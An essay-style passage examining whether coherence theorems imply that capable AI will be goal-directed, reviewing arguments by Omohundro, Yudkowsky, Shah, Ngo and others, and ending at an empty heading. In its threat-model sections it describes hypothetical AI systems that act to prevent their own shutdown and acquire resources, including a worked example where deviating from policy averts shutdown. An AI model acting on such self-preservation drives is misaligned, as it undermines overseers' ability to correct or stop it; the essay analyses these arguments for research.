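# Trivial and substantive readings of the claim that AI will be goal-directed

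## The argument from coherence to dangerous goals, and its two readings

Economists and philosophers developed expected utility theory, the standard mathematical account of how a person should choose under uncertainty. Since the late 2000s, writers on AI risk have also used it to predict what very capable AI systems will be like. Their predictions rely on coherence arguments, which are meant to show that a system that does not maximize expected utility will accept losses it could have avoided. Some people conclude from these arguments that advanced AI will pursue goals of its own, and that it will be dangerous if those goals are wrong.

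Critics accept much of the mathematics but deny that it leads to this conclusion. They object mostly to the phrase "goal-directed", which can cover any behaviour at all or only behaviour of a particular kind. A few definitions and a small example help show where the meaning shifts.

### Policies, histories and utilities

For example, a delivery cart might carry one parcel across a campus each morning. It has a camera pointed at the sky, and it can take a short open path or a long covered one. The cart's *history* at any point is everything that has happened so far, including the skies it photographed, the paths it took, and whether each parcel arrived wet or dry. A *world-state* is how things stand at a single moment, such as the parcel being on the desk and dry. The cart's *policy* is the rule that gives a path for every possible history, even those that never occur.

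A *utility function* assigns numbers to outcomes, with higher numbers for more preferred ones. Suppose a dry parcel that arrives early gets 10, a dry parcel that arrives late gets 7, and a wet parcel gets 0. When the sky is cloudy, the chance of rain is 40 percent, so the open path has an expected utility of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, and the covered path has 7. When the sky is clear, the chance of rain is 10 percent, so the open path has 9 and the covered path still has 7. An expected utility maximizer therefore takes the covered path when the sky is cloudy and the open path when it is clear.

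The philosopher Adam Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, gives the general formula. For an act *a*,

EU(*a*) = Σ Cr(*s*) · U(*s*ₐ),

where the sum runs over the possible states of the world *s*, Cr(*s*) is the agent's degree of belief that *s* is the actual state, and U(*s*ₐ) is the utility of what happens if the agent does *a* in that state.

Suppose an engineer watches the cart for a year without opening it. The cart always goes under cover when the sky is cloudy and never when it is clear. From these choices she can derive the cart's *revealed preference* for a late dry parcel over a 60 percent chance of an early one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on preferences draws a similar contrast between the preferences of rational individuals, which logicians usually study, and actual preferences "as revealed in behaviour", which interest psychologists.

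The engineer cannot recover the original numbers, though. If she keeps 10 and 0 fixed, anything between 6 and 9 for the late parcel predicts the same choices. The cart may not even contain such numbers. One line of code, "if cloudy, take the covered path", would produce the same record, and the cart would then behave *as if* it maximized expected utility without calculating it. Bales distinguishes between an AI system that calculates expected utility from an explicit utility function and one whose behaviour merely fits the model. He works with the weaker, as-if claim because the difference does not matter for predicting a system's behaviour.

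### The four axioms

In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern worked out exactly which preferences a utility function can represent in this way. They considered preferences among lotteries, which give each possible outcome a probability, and laid down four axioms.

- *Completeness*: for any two lotteries, the agent prefers one to the other or is indifferent between them.
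- *Transitivity*: if the agent likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, then it likes A at least as much as C.
- *Continuity*: if the agent prefers A to B and B to C, then it will give up B for a gamble between A and C when the chance of A is high enough, and will keep B when the chance of C is high enough.
- *Independence*: if the agent prefers A to B, then it also prefers some chance of A to the same chance of B, so long as the remaining probability goes to the same third lottery in both cases.

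An agent's ranking of lotteries matches their ranking by expected utility, for some utility function, if and only if its preferences satisfy all four axioms. The axioms don't specify which outcomes should have high utility or what kind of thing an outcome is.

### The standard argument

The argument for danger puts this theorem in the middle, with a claim about capability before it and a claim about goals after it:

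1. Sufficiently capable AI systems will avoid dominated strategies. (A strategy is dominated if some available alternative never does worse and sometimes does better.)
2. A system that avoids dominated strategies maximizes expected utility.
3. A system that maximizes expected utility is goal-directed.
4. A capable goal-directed system with the wrong goals is dangerous.

So sufficiently capable AI systems will be dangerous unless they have the right goals.

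The usual starting point is "The Basic AI Drives", a 2008 paper by the computer scientist Steve Omohundro. *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a short presentation of the paper, gives the example of someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis. She will drive in circles, using up time and energy without ending up anywhere she likes better. Business competition and natural selection remove this kind of irrationality only where some competitor is currently exploiting it. A system that can inspect and rewrite itself would consider every possible vulnerability, and would have a reason to remove each one unless doing so took too many resources. In the limit, Omohundro argued, it behaves like the rational agent of economics. He went on to derive more specific drives. A chess-playing robot can't play if it is turned off, so it will act to prevent that.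 It will also try to acquire resources, because almost any goal is easier to reach with more of them.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, developed the argument in two essays for Arbital, a website of explanations. In Arbital's *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent*, the circular traveller pays 50 dollars for each taxi ride and ends up where he began, 150 dollars poorer. The agent or its programmers could notice the waste, or a training process that rewards better results could weed it out, even if nobody cares about rationality as such. Yudkowsky does not expect perfect coherence, which would take too much computation. He argues that the system would look coherent from outside, because it could have found and removed any inconsistency that is simple enough for humans to predict in advance and harmful enough to matter.

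The companion essay, *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), mainly argues for step 2, and it shows that violating independence can also cost money. Its example adapts a pair of choices made famous by the economist Maurice Allais. Most people prefer a certain $1 million to a 90 percent chance of $5 million, but prefer a 45 percent chance of $5 million to a 50 percent chance of $1 million. No utility function fits both preferences. If getting nothing has utility 0, the first preference requires U(1 million) > 0.9 × U(5 million), while the second requires 0.45 × U(5 million) > 0.5 × U(1 million). Halving both sides of the first inequality gives the reverse of the second, so they can't both hold.

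Someone with both preferences can lose two pennies for no gain. A coin toss will decide whether she gets nothing or goes on to a prize round, and a switch determines whether that round offers a certain million or a 90 percent chance of five million. The switch starts on the certain million. Before the toss, she is comparing a 50 percent chance of one million with a 45 percent chance of five million, so she pays a penny to move the switch to the five million. If she wins the toss, she is comparing a certain million with a 90 percent chance of five million, so she pays another penny to move it back. Yudkowsky calls such demonstrations intuitive arguments that a theorem ought to exist, and philosophers dispute whether a penalty of this kind supports each of the four axioms.

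The same essay also makes clear how little step 2 establishes. Its main character, Robert, is a hospital administrator who wants to save as many lives as he can on a fixed budget. If he succeeds, his spending must look as though he puts a consistent price on a life. Suppose he accepts every option that costs under $500,000 per life, rejects every option over $600,000, and is offered nothing in between. Then prices of $510,000 and $590,000 both fit his decisions. Robert may never have let himself think of a figure, which puts him in the same position as the cart.

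Bales has since stated the premises of this reasoning explicitly. One is that an agent who violates any of the axioms can be led through a series of trades to a guaranteed loss. Another is that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI roughly comparable to humans across cognitive tasks, will not be exploitable in this way. Together they imply that such AI will behave as if it maximizes expected utility. Bales then adds a premise he calls "informativeness", which is that knowing this helps people make practically useful predictions about what the AI will do. Although the modelling conclusion does not strictly need this premise, as Bales points out, an argument for danger needs it, or something close to it, at step 3.

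### Equivocation

Equivocation is the use of one word or phrase in two senses, so that an argument seems valid when it is not. A familiar example is the argument that everyone is selfish. Its first premise is that people always do what they want, since even a passenger who gives up her seat on the bus must have wanted to. Its second is that a person who always does what she wants is selfish. The first premise is true if "what she wants" covers any motive, but then it is nearly empty. The second is true only if the phrase means something like her own comfort, and in that sense the passenger did not do what she wanted. If the phrase has the same meaning throughout, one of the premises is false.

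The meaning of "goal-directed" can shift in the same way. It can mean as-if maximization, where a system is goal-directed if its behaviour fits some utility function. It can also mean, more substantively, that the system steers towards particular outcomes over time and across changed circumstances.

If the covered path is closed for repairs on a cloudy morning, a cart that steers towards dry parcels will look for other cover or wait to see whether it rains, while a cart that runs on the single line of code will drive up to the barrier and stop. On ordinary mornings the two carts behave identically, and as-if maximization is true of both.

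### The argument with one meaning at a time

With "goal-directed" meaning as-if maximization throughout, the argument reads:

1. Sufficiently capable AI systems will avoid dominated strategies.
2. A system that avoids dominated strategies behaves as if it maximizes expected utility, for some utility function.
3. Such a system is goal-directed, in the sense that its behaviour fits some utility function.
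4. A capable system whose behaviour fits some utility function is dangerous if the function is the wrong one. **(Fails.)**

Step 3 is now true by definition, but this creates a problem at step 4, because every policy fits some utility function. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher whose 2018 essay on coherence arguments set off much of the later debate, gave the example of a robot that just twitches. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) also mentions another of his examples, an agent that always takes the option labelled "A". Both fit a utility function, and neither is a threat to anybody.

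Stressing that the function must be the wrong one does not help the argument. Shah imagines a utility function that gives 1 to some complete histories of the world and 0 to the rest, and that mistakenly gives 1 to a history in which he needlessly stubs his toe. That function is slightly wrong, but the mistake leads only to a stubbed toe. People who worry about slightly wrong utility functions have in mind errors about large matters, such as whether humans care that their experiences reflect reality. Functions with errors of that sort are a small and special subset of all the possible ones, and steps 1 to 3 give no reason to expect an AI's function to be among them.

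With the substantive meaning throughout, the argument reads:

1. Sufficiently capable AI systems will avoid dominated strategies.
2. A system that avoids dominated strategies behaves as if it maximizes expected utility, for some utility function.
3. A system that behaves this way steers towards particular outcomes over time and across changed circumstances. **(Fails.)**
4. A capable system that steers towards the wrong outcomes is dangerous.

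Here step 4 is a serious claim, and the gap in the argument is now at step 3. The twitching robot is again the counterexample. In *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, Ronny Fernandez reduces Shah's objection to two premises, that any behaviour maximizes some utility function and that not all behaviours are goal-directed. It follows that maximizing some utility function does not make behaviour goal-directed. Fernandez thinks Shah overlooks an important connection between coherence and goals, but he accepts the inference as technically sound. Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, uses the same reasoning to reconstruct Shah's case in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*. However, she thinks coherence still exerts some pressure towards goals.

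Shah also brings out how odd step 3 is by considering a deterministic world in which the AI can predict everything perfectly. If AI is dangerous in our world, it should be dangerous in that one too. But without uncertainty, most of the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms are irrelevant. The remaining requirement is roughly transitivity: an AI that chooses A over B and B over C also chooses A over C. It is hard to believe that a threat to humanity follows from transitivity.

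The conclusion could still be true. Shah agrees that nobody would set out to build a superintelligent twitching robot. But he replies that this is an empirical fact about the people and processes that build AI, not a consequence of the theorem, so anyone who relies on it needs to defend it as a new premise.

Omohundro's talk also shifts between two meanings of "utility function". The expected utility theorem, as he describes it, concerns agents that behave *as if* they maximize a utility function. A few minutes later he discusses a utility function that the system stores explicitly and guards against tampering. His reason is that a system that modifies itself needs clearly defined goals, or else an accident or malicious suggestion might turn an agent that loves books into one that burns them. This may well be right, but it is an additional claim about self-modifying systems, not part of the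 theorem. The difference matters to the argument because Shah himself would expect a system that maximizes an explicitly represented utility function to be goal-driven most of the time, since a function that a system can store has to be relatively simple, and simple functions seem especially likely to produce goal-directed behaviour.

### Did anyone argue this way?

Omohundro, at least, assumed goal-directedness rather than trying to derive it from coherence. He began by defining an intelligent system as one that is "attempting to accomplish some goal" through the actions most likely to accomplish it, and introduced expected utility and the various drives afterwards. One can question how widely he applied the definition. He said that it made no difference whether the system was built from neural networks, theorem provers or genetic algorithms, and that "almost every" sufficiently powerful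 AI system would converge on the same architecture. A listener could easily think he had shown that all these systems would have goals, when he had stipulated it.

Yudkowsky's case is more contentious. Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher who reviewed Shah's essay, agrees with its core point that theorems like von Neumann and Morgenstern's do not imply goal-directed behaviour, and thinks it was important to correct anyone who believed otherwise. But she doubts that Yudkowsky made that mistake. She reads him as claiming only that *if* an agent is goal-directed, it must be an expected utility maximizer, so expected utility is the right mathematical model for such agents.

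A fair amount in the essays supports her. The general principle in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* applies to an agent that one can sensibly view as doing as well as possible "at anything", which already presupposes that the agent is trying to do something. Yudkowsky repeats that coherence does not determine what an agent should value. He ends by asking how a sufficiently advanced machine intelligence would look to us by default if we could not see it running in circles, and he answers in terms of probabilities, utility functions and expected utility. In his Arbital essay, he even warns developers against safety plans that rely on an advanced agent becoming coherent. Bales, who traces his own version of the argument to Omohundro and Yudkowsky, also notes that Yudkowsky's views are more nuanced than that version suggests.

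Shah replies that it hardly matters whether Yudkowsky literally makes the stronger claim, because his essay and talks seem to say that the theorems lead to goal-directed agents, and readers come away believing it. A year after publishing his own essay, Shah wrote that the correction would have been extremely useful to him a little over two years earlier, and that he had heard of others who found it useful. This evidence is anecdotal and concerns only what readers believed. Kosoy's account of what Yudkowsky wrote seems more accurate, but Shah is probably right that the four-step version spread regardless.

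Kosoy's reading does not rescue that version. It removes step 3 but assumes at the start that the system has goals, which needs support from something other than the theorems. She concedes that even given this assumption, calling an agent an expected utility maximizer is not very informative until one restricts the utility functions it might have. She takes goal-directed AI seriously instead because she thinks that defending the world against dangerous AI would require very sophisticated long-term plans, and that the ability to produce such plans is almost by definition goal-directed. Shah does not think that planning ability implies goals, but he too thinks people are likely to build goal-directed systems.

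## Why any behaviour maximizes some utility function

The twitching robot works as a counterexample only because every policy, however pointless, fits some utility function. The proof of this takes a few lines. Shah, in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, supposes that an observer knows a system's whole policy, and so can tell what it will do after any history *h*. The observer can then write down a utility function directly:

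U(*h*, *a*) = 1 if the policy takes action *a* after history *h*, and 0 otherwise.

The system gets one unit of utility at each step for doing what it was going to do anyway.

### A two-step example

Suppose a machine chooses between L and R twice and then stops. Its policy is to start with L and to choose R at the second step, whatever came first. There are four possible histories:

| History | Utility at step 1 | Utility at step 2 | Total |
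|---|---|---|---|
| L, then L | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| L, then R | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| R, then L | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| R, then R | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The machine produces the second history, which has the highest total, so it maximizes U. If its policy were to choose L both times, the same method would give "L, then L" a total of 2. This works whatever L and R do, whether L plays a tune or launches a rocket.

The example still works if the world responds unpredictably to each choice. The machine gets 1 at every step whatever happens, and no other policy can get more than 1 at any step. So if every history has the same number of steps, the machine's policy has the highest expected utility.

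### When a departure pays

Shah pointed to an earlier version of the construction in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018). Leike, Krueger and colleagues used it there to support a method for aligning AI. They wanted to learn a reward function from a user's feedback and then train an AI system to maximize it, so they had to show that a suitable reward function exists. Let H be the set of histories in which the system behaves as the user intends. If H isn't empty, one can reward the system every few steps if and only if its history so far belongs to H, and the best policy will then stay within H. Leike and colleagues add that this is only an existence proof, which leaves open whether a real model could represent such a function or learn it from a reasonable amount of data.

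In a comment on Shah's essay, one of that paper's authors pointed out a difference between the two versions. In the paper's version, a history that contains a forbidden action never gets back into H, so the rewards stop for good. Under Shah's formula, the system can depart from its policy once and start collecting utility again at the next step. The difference matters when the system's actions affect how many steps there will be.

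For example, suppose a policy leads to shutdown after two steps, so it earns 2. An alternative follows the policy at the first step but departs from it at the second, which prevents the shutdown and adds ten more steps. The policy prescribes actions for these ten steps too, because a policy covers every possible history. If the alternative takes those actions, it earns 1 + 0 + 10 = 11. The original policy is therefore not optimal for the function that was supposed to fit it.

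Keeping utility at 0 for ever after the first departure fixes this. The alternative then has a total utility of 1 + 0 + 0 = 1, which is less than 2, so the original policy is optimal again. This changes only the last row of the table above, from 1 to 0. Shah accepted the point and explained that he had been assuming a process that never ends. A departure can't add steps to such a process, so either version works.

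*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) avoids the problem by using penalties. It proves that any policy is optimal for some reward function of the kind used in reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error to collect numerical rewards. The function gives 0 for any action the policy might take in the current state and −1 for any other action. The policy scores 0, which is the highest possible score because no reward is positive. In the shutdown example, the departure scores −1, and the ten extra steps add nothing to offset this.

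If the policy never randomizes, it is the only optimal one under this function. If it does randomize, other policies can be optimal too. For example, if a machine tosses a coin at every step to choose between L and R, both actions get 0, so a machine that always chooses L does just as well. No other utility function could make coin-tossing the only optimal policy, because the expected utility of a random mixture of policies is an average of their expected utilities, and an average can't exceed the largest value in it.

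The coin-tosser's function gives the same number to everything. This is the easiest way to fit a utility function to behaviour, because every policy maximizes a constant function. Skalse and colleagues call such rewards "trivial", but the preferences they represent satisfy the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. An agent that is indifferent between all lotteries has complete and transitive preferences, and continuity and independence constrain only agents that prefer one lottery to another. Requiring the utility function to favour what the system does over the alternatives would exclude constant functions, but it would exclude hardly any behaviour, because the repaired version of Shah's function meets that requirement for any policy that doesn't randomize.

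### The robot that only twitches

Shah uses a few silly examples to show that an agent can maximize a utility function without having a goal. One is a robot that constantly twitches. Another is an agent whose policy was made by choosing an action at random for each possible history. Neither steers towards particular outcomes, but both maximize a utility function, and nobody can exploit either. If a swindler offers the robot a taxi ride from Memphis to New York, it just twitches and doesn't pay. Shah finds it hard to attribute any preferences to such a robot, so it isn't clear what exploiting it would mean.

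Shah argues that a twitching robot could in principle be intelligent, in reply to the objection that such agents are stupid and only very intelligent systems are a concern. The robot might have an excellent model of the world and know how to bring about many outcomes, without any of this affecting its movements. Someone could inspect its internals to predict the future. If "intelligent" excludes this robot by definition, then the word already includes having goals, and people would have to ask whether they need systems that are intelligent in that sense or could get the same benefits from something else.

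Fernandez's *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* distinguishes this robot from one that has twitching as its goal. A robot that maximized the probability of its twitching, or tried to twitch for as long as possible, would be dangerous, and Shah agrees. A breakdown would stop it from twitching, so it would have reason to prevent breakdowns, and perhaps to acquire spare parts, electricity and whatever else might help. Shah's robot is more like a random number generator wired to some motors. Its utility function assigns 1 to whatever its twitching actually leads to and 0 to everything else. If a motor burns out, the function must have assigned 1 to the history in which the motor burned out at that exact moment.

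How a robot that values twitching behaves depends on the details of its utility function. If every twitch counts equally, a robot that maximizes the total will skip one twitch to oil its motor when that makes a thousand later twitches possible. But if each twitch counts a third as much as the one before, as in a function that came up in the discussion of Shah's essay, all the later twitches together are worth only 1/3 + 1/9 + 1/27 + … = 1/2 of the current one. The robot then does best by twitching at every step, no matter how many later twitches it could secure by skipping one.

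Even a robot that pursued this function would not be equivalent to the random number generator. Another participant in the discussion pointed out that something might physically stop the robot from twitching. A robot that calculated expected utility from the function would then do whatever let it twitch again soonest, while the random number generator would keep sending signals to a jammed motor. The reply was that twitching is always an available action in the usual mathematical models, and that if a different model were spelled out, some other function would make constant twitching optimal. This is a good defence of the mathematical claim, but it also means that a function can fit everything a robot does within a model and still mislead people about what the robot will do when the model breaks down.

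### Earlier proofs by Dewey and Zambrano

Daniel Dewey had already proved a version of the result in "Learning What to Value" (2011), a paper about how to design AI systems that don't simply maximize a reward signal. He used the term O-maximizers, short for observation-utility maximizers, for agents that maximize the expected value of a utility function over their whole history of interaction. He had shown that reward maximizers have a characteristic pattern of behaviour, but he couldn't show the same for O-maximizers, because every agent can be rewritten as one. For any agent A, a utility function can assign 1 to a history if every action in it is the one A would have taken at that point, and 0 otherwise. The O-maximizer with this function does exactly what A does.

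Dewey's function judges the history as a whole, so a single departure reduces the utility to 0 and nothing afterwards can restore it. His version therefore doesn't have the problem with shutdown. But as with Shah's construction, one must already know what A would do to write the function down. One critic of Dewey's proof complained that A is still inside the supposed maximizer, choosing every action, and that the new agent merely labels the result with a 1. A commenter on Shah's essay called this kind of construction the "Texas Sharpshooter Utility Function", after the man who fires at a barn and then paints a target around the bullet holes.

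Economists often argue that people don't maximize expected utility, because people's behaviour looks inconsistent with expected utility theory. In *Testable implications of subjective expected utility theory* (2004, published in *Games and Economic Behavior* in 2005), Zambrano finds that no behaviour is inconsistent with the theory if an analyst sees only a sequence of actions and knows nothing about the agent's payoffs or beliefs.

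Zambrano's example is a person who decides each day whether to carry an umbrella. She has an ordinary utility function, which assigns 1 to having the umbrella in the rain or leaving it at home in the sun, and 0 otherwise. The analyst then chooses her beliefs to suit her actions. He supposes that she thought the chance of rain was 3/4 on days when she takes the umbrella, and 1/4 on days when she leaves it. Whatever she does has an expected utility of 3/4, against 1/4 for the alternative, so she maximizes expected utility every day.

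Even if she carried the umbrella through a month of sunshine and left it at home in every storm, the analyst could describe her as a rational person with terrible forecasts. Zambrano proves that these forecasts can all come from a single initial probability distribution over endless sequences of weather, which she updates in the normal way as the days go by, so they need not be unrelated guesses.

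Shah and Dewey choose a utility function to fit the behaviour, while Zambrano chooses beliefs to fit it and can keep the utility function sensible. Banning strange utility functions is therefore not enough to remove the problem, because a sensible one still fits any sequence of actions if the observer can choose the system's beliefs freely.

Zambrano also examines how much the analyst would have to know before the theory could fail. It isn't enough to know that the umbrella carrier treats the order of wet and dry days as irrelevant, so that only the numbers of each matter to her. She might be certain from the start that it rains on, say, 40 percent of days, and have a utility function that makes both actions equally good at that rate. She would then always be indifferent, and any sequence of actions would be optimal.

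But suppose the analyst also knows that she began with an open mind about the rate and has been learning it from experience. Her beliefs must then approach the true frequency of rain, whatever it turns out to be, so the analyst can no longer adjust them to fit her actions. He would need a different utility function for each possible frequency, so no single one can explain her behaviour. Zambrano concludes that the theory has testable consequences in practice, because analysts usually make further assumptions of this kind. He compares this with the familiar principle in the philosophy of science that no core set of theoretical assumptions can be contradicted in isolation.

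### No forecast, and no reassurance

Suppose someone has recorded a thousand of a machine's choices between L and R and wants to predict the next one. She can construct two utility functions that both fit the whole record, one that rates L higher at the next step and one that rates R higher. Knowing that the machine maximizes some utility function gives her no reason to prefer either. The same holds for any record because, as AI Impacts points out, an agent could always have a utility function that rates its actual history above every other.

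Utility functions are usually useful because they are much shorter than the behaviour they describe, as Shah explained in a later comment. With ten possible outcomes, there are 45 pairs to choose between, but if an agent's choices are transitive, a ranking of the ten outcomes describes all 45. Lotteries over the outcomes make the number of possible choices infinite, but if the agent obeys the axioms, ten numbers still describe all of them. The function U(*h*, *a*) is no shorter than the policy it came from, because it needs an entry for every action after every history.

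None of this is evidence that AI is safe. A twitching robot fits some utility function, and so does a system planning to take over the world. Learning that a system fits one therefore shouldn't change anyone's estimate of how dangerous it is.

Shah was explicit about how little he was arguing against. He distinguishes two reasons for expecting AI systems to be goal-directed. One is that intelligence alone implies it, and the other is that humans are particularly likely to build systems of that kind. His essay attacks only the claim about intelligence. Its positive suggestion is modest too: since a system can fit a utility function without being goal-directed, researchers could try to build useful systems like that. A year later Shah wrote that the essay does not say the arguments for AI risk are wrong, only that they rest on intuitions and not on provable theorems. He had also come to think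 it more likely that deep reinforcement learning would produce very capable AI, which made him expect powerful systems to be goal-directed more than he had before, though he did not think it was clear that this kind of training leads to goals. (Whether it does is a separate question, and some of Shah's critics think it settles the matter.)

The co-author who suggested the repair thought one could recover most of the argument for goal-directedness by considering what is physically possible to build. A policy made of random draws needs a table with an entry for every history. With two options per step, there are 2³⁰⁰ histories of 300 steps, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Real systems must therefore be simpler, and he expected simpler systems to be intuitively more coherent. Shah replied that a randomly twitching robot is easy enough to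 build, but he had some sympathy with the broader point. I think his reply succeeds against the claim that physical limits *require* goals. It is much weaker against the claim that they make goals more likely, which is a new premise about which systems people can build.

### Choices the system never faced

A reviewer of Shah's essay called it "wildly misleading" to say that all behaviour can be rationalized as expected utility maximization, partly because people can often find out what a system would do in situations that don't arise. Shah conceded that maximization isn't vacuous once one knows this counterfactual behaviour.

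A policy covers histories that never occur, but only within a particular environment, with particular options and odds. One can also ask what the system would choose if the options or odds were different, and require a single utility function to account for all the answers. Zambrano cites a similar point from the economist Larry Epstein, who argued that an analyst can refute expected utility theory only by observing choices from at least two different sets of options, with the agent's beliefs unchanged between them.

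Many utility functions for money fit either of the two choices people often make in the Allais paradox. Only an observer who sees both choices can tell that they are inconsistent with maximizing expected utility.

Skalse and colleagues give an even smaller example. A system is in one of two places, 0 or 1, and at each step it chooses where to be next. It has four policies that don't randomize: always go to 0, always go to 1, stay put, and always switch. Rewards depend on the current place and the choice, and each step's reward counts half as much as the one before. Each of the four policies is best under some reward function, but reward functions can produce only 12 of the 24 ways to rank all four without ties.

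For instance, no reward function ranks both "stay put" and "always switch" above both "always go to 0" and "always go to 1". The average value of the two "always go" policies is three quarters of the value of staying put plus one quarter of the value of switching, so it can't be lower than both. A system whose second and third choices followed this ranking would not be maximizing any such reward function, though its favourite policy alone would fit one. The limit comes from attaching rewards to single steps. A utility function that could assign any number to any complete history would fit all 24 rankings, so how much we can learn from the counterfactual choices depends on what counts as an outcome.

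The reviewer expected coherence theorems to have real content even for a bacterium searching for food, because food and energy are limited and one can check whether the bacterium uses them efficiently. Shah agreed that for a particular system it is often easy to see which resources to consider, and that the theorems then lead to predictions that could be false. He was criticizing the abstract argument, which assumes only that the system is intelligent or coherent and so provides no counterfactual choices to examine. He said that if counterfactual behaviour did turn out to establish some kind of goal-directedness, he would change his title to "Coherence arguments do not imply AI risk" and leave the essay mostly unchanged.

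## How the choice of outcomes decides what coherence rules out

The statement that a system maximizes utility has no content until someone specifies which outcomes the utility is defined over. The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms don't specify this. They constrain only preferences among lotteries over a given list of outcomes. If an economist defines outcomes as sums of money, she will find that many people violate the axioms. If she also distinguishes outcomes by when the money arrives, the violations can disappear, because two questions answered a minute apart then offer different outcomes.

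Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, applied this point to the argument about AI in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019), a response to Yudkowsky's claim that sufficiently optimized agents will look coherent from outside. The axioms describe an agent's preferences at a single moment, among outcomes of which only one will happen, whereas Yudkowsky's claim is about behaviour observable over time. Applying the axioms to such behaviour requires deciding what an agent is choosing between whenever it acts. Ngo considered two possibilities, world-states and complete histories, and found problems with both.

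### The round trip

In Ngo's example, a traveller pays $50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 to go on to Berkeley, and $50 to return to San Francisco. She could have stayed in any of the three cities.

Suppose that the outcomes are world-states. Let V(F), V(J) and V(B) be what it is worth to her, in dollars, to be in San Francisco, San Jose and Berkeley, including whatever she can go on to do from there. By paying for the three trips, she reveals that

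V(J) − V(F) ≥ 50,
V(B) − V(J) ≥ 50,
V(F) − V(B) ≥ 50.

The left-hand sides add up to 0 and the right-hand sides to 150, so no values satisfy all three inequalities. Her choices are incoherent.

If the outcomes are histories, there is no contradiction, because she may like round trips and prefer a history in which she goes in a circle to one in which she stays at home with an extra $150. Whatever she does, some utility function ranks her actual history highest, so no sequence of choices is incoherent when outcomes are histories.

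Yudkowsky uses a circular journey of this kind as a standard example of incoherence, so Ngo infers that he can't be treating histories as the outcomes. But the coherence theorems apply equally well to states and histories, and none requires an agent's utility function to be about states. Someone who expects advanced AI to care about states needs a separate argument, and Ngo knew of no compelling one.

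He also thought that states are a poor fit for what people want. Suppose an author wants at least one person to read her book in each of the next thousand years. No single moment contains enough information to determine whether she has succeeded. In the year 3000 there may be no record of whether anyone opened the book in 2417, or somebody may have forged one. Adding up some utility for each year in which someone reads the book doesn't capture her goal either, because 999 years would then be worth almost as much as a thousand, and she wanted an unbroken run.

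Shah gave Ngo a similar example of a musician who wants to play all of a great song, and who would not be satisfied with playing the last note while falsely believing he had played the rest. Ngo suggests that much of ordinary morality works the same way. A person who cares about keeping promises cares about how the present came about, and two world-states can be alike in every way she could check even if she broke a promise on the way to only one of them.

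Some goals that developers might want to give an AI system are also about histories. Ngo mentions Eric Drexler's proposal to build AI as a collection of services, each with a limit on the time and resources it uses. Another example, from the later debate, is a share-trading system whose utility function gives it 1 for copying a ruthlessly profitable trader when the trader's next move is legal, and 1 for doing nothing when it isn't. This system maximizes utility just as well as one whose utility depends only on its bank balance, but it won't break the law to increase its balance. If coherence required utilities over states alone, it would count against systems like these, which seem neither irrational nor especially dangerous.

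An engineer could avoid the problem the way computer scientists often do, by adding a tally to the state, such as the number of years in a row in which somebody has read the book. But the state then includes some of the history, and the more history it includes, the less the axioms rule out. Ngo considers an extreme version in a footnote. If the laws of physics are reversible, the exact state of the universe today already contains its entire past, so any goal about histories is also a goal about states. He sets this aside because forecasts about AI shouldn't depend on such fine details of physics. He adds that if someone insists on it, preferences over states have all the same problems as preferences over histories.

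### No two states are the same

When outcomes are states, coherence may also rule nothing out for the more mundane reason that the traveller never returns to quite the state she left. When she is back in San Francisco, she is a little older, she may have sunburn, and she remembers San Jose and Berkeley. If V(F) is the value of the state she left and V(F′) the value of the state she returns to, the third inequality becomes V(F′) − V(B) ≥ 50. The three inequalities then add up to V(F′) − V(F) ≥ 150, which is a possible preference.

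People often ignore small differences between outcomes. If someone refuses an ice cream and accepts the same offer a second later, Ngo would call that inconsistent, even though accepting the second offer leaves them with both an ice cream and a memory of refusing one. Nobody expects them to care about the exact pattern of static on a television either. But the axioms allow an agent to care immensely about such details.

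Leaving memories out of the description of the state doesn't solve the problem either, because it makes exploration look incoherent. Someone who leaves a good restaurant to try an unknown one, finds it bad and returns has spent money to end up where she started. She has also learned something that may have been worth the money, but a description without memories omits it.

Even if we restrict outcomes to sums of money at a fixed date, coherence may still rule out little. The Allais choices conflict only because the same sums, one million and five million, appear in both. A person who never faces the same sum twice could have quite different attitudes to £1, £1.01 and £1.02 without her choices revealing an inconsistency.

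Ngo therefore concludes that Yudkowsky's claim is substantive only if it is about outcomes sorted by the features humans consider important, leaving out those that extend over time. But the mathematics gives no reason to sort them that way. He would rather give up formal coherence as a way of predicting real behaviour and use Shah's notion of goal-directedness, which is openly subjective and doesn't exclude goals that people really have.

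Ngo later added a note saying he was no longer confident that his two definitions were useful, although he stood by the essay's overall argument. When he reworked the essay, he acknowledged that even the definition in terms of states rules out nothing without limits on how often an agent may be indifferent and what it may believe. These gaps weaken his own definitions, but they don't help the argument he was criticizing.

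One reader tried to rescue that argument by choosing the outcomes differently. He proposed treating two histories as the same outcome if no optimization process in our world, such as a person, a company or a training procedure, is likely to care about the difference between them. If a robot twitches in a random sequence, for example, nobody cares whether it uses that exact sequence or another one. Both sequences therefore belong to the same outcome, and no utility function can reward one without rewarding the other. Under this definition, coherence rules out some behavior, but a utility function can still reward goals like the thousand-year book, because people care about them.

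This divides up outcomes better than either of Ngo's ways, but it relies on facts about what people care about and what training procedures select for. Ngo replied with Shah's point that an argument from such facts no longer depends on the theorem. If we already know those facts, it isn't clear how much coherence adds.

### Maurice stays at home

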